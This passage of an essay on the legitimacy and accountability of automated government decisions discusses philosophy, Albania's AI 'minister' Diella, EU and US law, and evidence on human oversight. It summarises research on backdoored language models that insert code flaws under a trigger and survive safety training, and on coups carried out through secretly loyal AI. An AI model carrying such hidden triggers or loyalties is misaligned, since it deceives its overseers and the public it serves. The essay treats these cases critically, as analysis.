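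Automation can also reduce errors and delay. The British pension program probably did, and the Home Office pilot saved time, at least while specialists were checking the summaries. Many American states let people seal an old conviction, but usually only if they apply. J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr (2020) found that just 6.5 percent of people in Michigan who became eligible to clear their records did so within five years. In 2019 Pennsylvania began to seal eligible records automatically, and it has since sealed tens of millions of cases.

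The Pennsylvania program uses the state's own court records, and its decisions favour the people concerned. If it overlooks someone, that person can still apply in the old way. Robodebt made demands on people who had little money, based on a guess about when they had earned their income, and it counted their silence against them. The government could instead have used the same tax data to decide whom to telephone.

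## Who may decide, and who answers for the decision

A program that made fewer mistakes than any official would avoid much of the criticism that Robodebt deserved, but it would still need legitimacy, which accuracy alone may not give it.

### Being right and being in charge

The argument for giving decisions to a skilled machine has three steps:

1. Some public decisions are better than others.
2. The machine makes the better decision more often than people do.
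3. Whoever decides better should have the power to decide.

The American philosopher David Estlund examined the same argument for rule by human experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He was willing to grant the first two steps but rejected the last. His reply to the expert was "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian may know what her neighbour should eat, but this gives her no right to control his diet.

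Estlund holds that power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Rule by experts fails this test because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, or suspect them of a bias that nobody has detected yet. The same objections apply to a machine. If a ministry names a language model as the best judge of housing policy, a tenant may reasonably ask who evaluated the model and what they counted as a good result.

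Results still matter on this view. Estlund thinks a coin toss would have no authority, even though it treats everybody equally, because democracy's authority depends partly on doing better than chance. Jason Brennan goes further in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that ignorant voters wrong their fellow citizens much as jurors wrong a defendant, who has a right to object, when they convict him without listening to the evidence. The example suggests that people have a claim to competent decisions, but a court that threw out the verdict would order a new trial with other jurors rather than let the best-informed spectator decide.

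Estlund's objection has less force against using a program to decide Ruth's claim than against using one to make the law behind it. Parliament has already chosen the income ceiling, and the housing officer's only authority over Ruth comes from parliament. If parliament gives the same job to a program, the program's authority comes from the same source. Letting a program choose the ceiling would require a much stronger answer to Estlund's objection.

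### Reasons that citizens can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher, a legal philosopher in Ireland, built on Estlund's work. Algocracy is his word for government in which algorithms structure and limit public decisions. He argued that a procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Secrecy can prevent this, for instance when a company won't reveal how its score works, but a law can require disclosure. Danaher worried more about systems whose reasoning nobody could follow even if everything were published. If the most accurate systems are also the most complex, a government that wants good results will have to give up some understanding. A human reviewer may not help much, because they can't follow the reasoning either.

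In *Artificially Intelligent Law*, Solum (2019) tests objections like this by imagining a junction in a future Shanghai where ten major roads, three highways and six light rail lines meet. After every human attempt to manage it has failed, the city hands it to an AI system that writes, enforces and revises the traffic rules. The system varies the rules at random to find out what works, and invents new signs. The fine for running an ordinary stop sign is 2,000 yuan, rising to 10,000 if the sign flashes, spins and changes colour. Cranes lift offenders' cars off the road, and an automated court can send serious offenders to jail. Within two years the traffic flows smoothly.

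Solum's test is to compare such a system with the human institutions that do this work now, above all regulatory agencies.

| Objection | Solum's comparison |
|---|---|
| Nobody elected the system | Legislatures already delegate rule-making to independent agencies, and could authorise a machine in the same way |
| Nobody can see how it makes its rules | The rules themselves must be public, since secret laws violate the rule of law. The process behind them may be obscure, but so are backroom deals in a legislature |
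| The constitution gives lawmaking to the legislature | American courts accept delegation if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow |
| It can't make exceptions for unusual cases | Human regulators may not be very good at this either, and a learning system might match them |

The test is a useful corrective because critics often compare machines with an idealized government. But it leaves out some of what makes delegation to an agency tolerable. A committee can question the agency's head under oath, and she knows she may lose her job. A legislature can also take back the agency's powers. If a city took back the traffic system's powers after twenty years, it might find that no engineer still knew how to run the junction.

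Traffic is also an easy case, since nearly everyone wants shorter trips. Solum extends the idea to climate policy, prisons and terrorism, where he acknowledges that the rules would leave some people worse off. A principle such as "cut emissions at the lowest cost" leaves the system to choose whether coal miners or farmers bear the losses. Agencies make choices like this too, so by Solum's test the system is no worse. Someone who thinks agencies already have too much power will conclude that neither agencies nor the system should make these choices.

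### The claim to a human judge

Some people would reject a machine judge even if parliament had authorised it and everyone could understand its reasons. They argue that judging a person without any human attention is an affront to dignity. A French law of 1978 reflected a similar view by barring courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson put the argument more precisely in 2019. They say that judgment in a democracy should be reversible, meaning that those who judge are also liable to be judged. A magistrate who jails a driver could one day be tried herself, but a program could not. This identifies a difference that measures of accuracy miss, though it fits many courts less well, since a wealthy judge ruling on housing benefit is unlikely ever to need it.

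The American legal scholar Anthony D'Amato had made the opposite case in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (1977). He imagined that people would still establish the facts, but a computer would apply the law. The law would become cheaper and more certain, because people could consult the computer before they acted, and judges' prejudices would no longer affect the result. A shopkeeper, for example, could find out whether her lease lets her sublet the back room without going to trial. Giving people this certainty is also a form of respect, because it helps them plan their lives.

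D'Amato's division of labour works less well where fact and law are mixed. Whether a rent is "reasonable" depends on the flat and on the purpose of the statute, and whoever describes the flat to the computer may decide the answer by how they describe it.

Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), argues that human decisions are often opaque and biased too, and that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better than a right to a human one. This is surely true for a prisoner whom a tired parole board wrongly keeps in prison. But the argument depends on someone being able to check the calibration, which is difficult where people disagree about the right answer.

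In experiments published in 2022, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans to rate the fairness of legal procedures run by a human or a machine judge. People thought the human fairer, but a hearing and understandable reasons raised the machine's ratings. A machine that gave people a hearing scored about as well as a human who didn't, so part of what people want from a human judge is a chance to speak. The experiments measured what people consider fair, and a program could satisfy people with a hearing that had no effect on its decision.

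### Wiener's answer to Dubarle

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener replied to Dubarle's article. He feared that people would use governing machines, "helpless by themselves", to increase their control over everyone else. He thought that leaders might also do this without machines, by governing with methods so indifferent to people that a machine could have designed them. He did not expect the machine itself to seize power, because it was far too crude to act on purposes of its own.

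Wiener had other reasons to distrust the project. *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006) describes a chapter of *Cybernetics* that compares society with an information-processing machine and then, near the end, rejects the use of mathematics in political analysis. Wiener argued that social scientists can't separate themselves from what they observe, and that their runs of statistics are too short to interpret without prior assumptions. A ruler could still do great harm with a machine that forecast badly. Wiener's warning about the owners of such machines holds up much better today than his remarks about how crude the machines were, which were true in 1950.

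Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Replacing officials with machines strengthens whoever controls the machines, whether or not they are in the right. On the night of 9 November 1989, a crowd gathered at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in East Berlin, and Harald Jäger, the officer in charge, opened the gate after getting no clear orders from his superiors. A program set to let through only people with valid papers would have kept it shut. But disobedience isn't always admirable. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, many Southern officials obstructed the ruling for years, and a program that assigned children to schools as the law required might have served those children better.

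Whoever can edit the rules of a rule program controls it. One person could lower Ruth's income ceiling for the whole country, though anyone with access to the rules could see the change. Control of a language model is spread among the company that trains it, the office that writes its standing instructions, and anyone who can secretly alter the model or those instructions. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write safe computer code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a tender program could favour one bidder under some rare condition and pass every test that didn't include it. The researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, so their result is not evidence that anyone has done the same to a model in government.

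In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe how a small group could seize a state if the AI systems in the state's army and ministries were loyal to the group, openly or secretly, or if nobody else had access to systems as capable. They recommend sharing access to the best systems among several institutions and making rules against building such loyalties into AI. These precautions are sensible even if such a coup is unlikely, because they would also expose ordinary corruption.

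### Fixed values and lost influence

A government can also lose the ability to change its standards of justice. Suppose Britain had trained an automated adviser on its statutes and judgments in 1950, and had then required every bill to be consistent with the standards of justice the system had learned. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967, and the system would probably have rated the reform as a departure from settled values. Reformers would also have needed the system's approval to replace those standards, whereas in Bibel's executive sclerosis change is merely laborious.

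People fix some values on purpose. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, and few Germans regret this. But German judges can still reconsider what dignity requires. Current language models are trained on reformers' writings as well as statutes, and can argue for either side. Their values become dangerously hard to revise mainly when an institution makes a model's approval binding, or when so many people consult the same model that they stop disagreeing.

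People can gradually lose influence over decisions without anyone deliberately taking it from them. Solum describes how this might happen to a trustee in a 1992 thought experiment. At first, a program helps the human trustee, who makes the decisions. Later, trusts perform worse when she overrides the program, so the people who set up the trusts instruct her to follow its investment advice. She now looks after thousands of trusts and spends hardly any time on each. Eventually, someone proposes doing without her to save her fee.

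*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this pattern to whole societies. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and states serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. As AI does more of this work, firms and governments that rely on people fall behind those that don't.
3. Institutions then have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less to bargain with.
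4. The losses reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers, for example, can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them.

No step requires a malicious program or a coup. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. The evidence on how oil affects democracy is disputed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

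Critics can also point out that people who do no paid work don't necessarily lose their influence, since pensioners are among the most powerful groups of voters in many countries. AI systems that really served their users could also warn them of what was happening and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a warning isn't enough where each company or country loses by holding back alone. That is a fair reply, but the outcome then depends on whether governments can agree on common rules, as they sometimes have, for example on chemicals that destroy ozone. The paper describes a possible path, but there is little evidence so far on how likely it is.

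### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a program called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Diella had started in January as a chatbot that helped people find government services online. Rama promised that public tenders would be free of corruption with its help. On 18 September its avatar, an animated woman in traditional dress, addressed parliament on the chamber's screens. "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," the avatar said, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fortune (2025) reports that opposition members saw the program as a way for the government to hide corruption.

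Diella's legal position was much weaker than the title of minister suggested. Article 100 of the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility, according to VoxNews' *What happens to responsibility when power has no human face?* Newsday reported that President Bajram Begaj did not call the role a ministerial post when journalists asked him whether the appointment violated the constitution. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual Ministry of Artificial Intelligence Diella", as quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. So Diella can't vote in cabinet or sign a decision as a minister, and Rama answers for whatever it does.

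That arrangement at least names somebody. A philosopher quoted by Channels TV feared that a machine offering the "right" answer would end deliberation. In Albania, the more immediate concern has been alleged corruption at AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports these accusations and describes Diella's work on tenders as still to come. AKSHI was still under investigation a year after Diella's appointment, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

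Reports conflict on what the program has achieved. Charter97 (2026) cites experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote in December 2025 that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That is hard to reconcile with the later report that its work on tenders had yet to begin. An IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, told DW that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest* raises the possibility that someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption. This is a small-scale example of Wiener's point, since bidders can still try to bribe the agency that maintains the program.

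### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies began to argue in public about whether people should ever hand such power to machines. Dean Ball, who leads work on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry silently expected AI to take over running governments and companies. He said people accepted this because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", and he urged his listeners to reject it. The Harvard Crimson reported the lecture in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), and Ball published it as a statement of his own views in *The Silent Consensus* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he couldn't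 see another.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also collected public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he suggested, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he had also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people then made worse decisions.

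Rivals had taken the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." At a conference that month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

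Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He said the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sided with him. Axios stood by its story, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender'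 free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

All of these executives sell systems that take over more and more work. None of them publicly defends government by AI, but they don't say where a task ends and government begins. People should use self-driving cars once statistics show that they are safer, and supporters of handing over decisions often cite this example. But the car goes where the passenger wants, and the passenger can choose not to get in, while nobody can opt out of a tax system. Many public decisions also fit both of Amodei's descriptions. A program that handles Ruth's claim from application to payment is both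 completing a task and exercising state power over her.

### What the law guarantees

European data protection law protects people like Ruth through Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the rule against fully automated significant decisions that the EU's highest court applied in the SCHUFA case. In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the procedure had actually used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

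Article 22 has wide exceptions. It allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. Germany, for example, lets authorities fully automate an administrative decision where a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Comparing Ruth's income with the ceiling would probably qualify, but a minister's decision to relax a time limit in special circumstances would not. The article also stops applying once a person really takes part in the decision, which is hard for a claimant to check because she seldom knows how long the officer looked at her file.

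The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. It classes as high-risk most AI that helps judges interpret facts and law, and AI that public authorities use to assess claims for essential benefits. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Those who use the systems must assign trained staff with the authority to intervene, and the Act mentions automation bias by name. Its preamble states that AI may support judges but that humans must make the final decision. Systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk rules, unless they profile people. Summarizing an interview might seem to be such a task, although the summary can affect every later step.

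Most of these protections don't apply yet. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned certain kinds of social scoring, as well as predicting crime from a person's profile alone. The high-risk rules for courts and benefits were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Authorities that already use such systems have until August 2030 to make them comply.

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so defendants have relied on the constitutional right to due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence he had received after COMPAS rated him a high risk. He couldn't examine how the program weighed his answers, because its maker treated this as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the information that went into the score and that the judge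 had other grounds for the sentence. But it required that judges receive a written warning about the score's limits, including doubts about its treatment of minorities.

A judge can't tell from a warning like this how far to discount a score of 8. Under the ruling, a defendant can object if the score decided his sentence, but the judge need only mention other reasons, and the defendant can't show how much weight the score really had. In SCHUFA the court could rely on a finding that a low score nearly always led banks to refuse a loan, but a single criminal sentence provides no evidence of that kind.

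The Houston school district used a private company's secret formula to rate teachers and could dismiss those with low ratings. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

### Evidence that human review works

Nearly all of these safeguards rely on a person who can correct the machine. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use such systems. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the required oversight. He also thought the policies could do harm by making it easier to adopt a flawed system and then blame the person who was supposed to watch it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple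 zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Solum's trustee, who signs for thousands of trusts she never looks at, would be one.

The European Commission's research centre tested human oversight in a study published in 2025. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did little to prevent discrimination. The cases were invented, but the participants were familiar with the kind of work involved.

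The evidence is better for review after the decision, when the person affected can add information. In 2023, private insurers in the American Medicare programme, using both staff and software, refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment. Patients and doctors appealed against roughly 12 percent of these refusals, and insurers reversed 82 percent of those at least in part, or about 10 percent of all refusals. The other 88 percent were never reviewed, though they were probably not all as weak as those appealed, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

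A benefits office could check the refusals that nobody appealed by giving a random sample of them to experienced officers, who would telephone the claimants and decide each case without seeing the program's answer. If the officers reversed many of the refusals, the office would know that a right to appeal wasn't enough.
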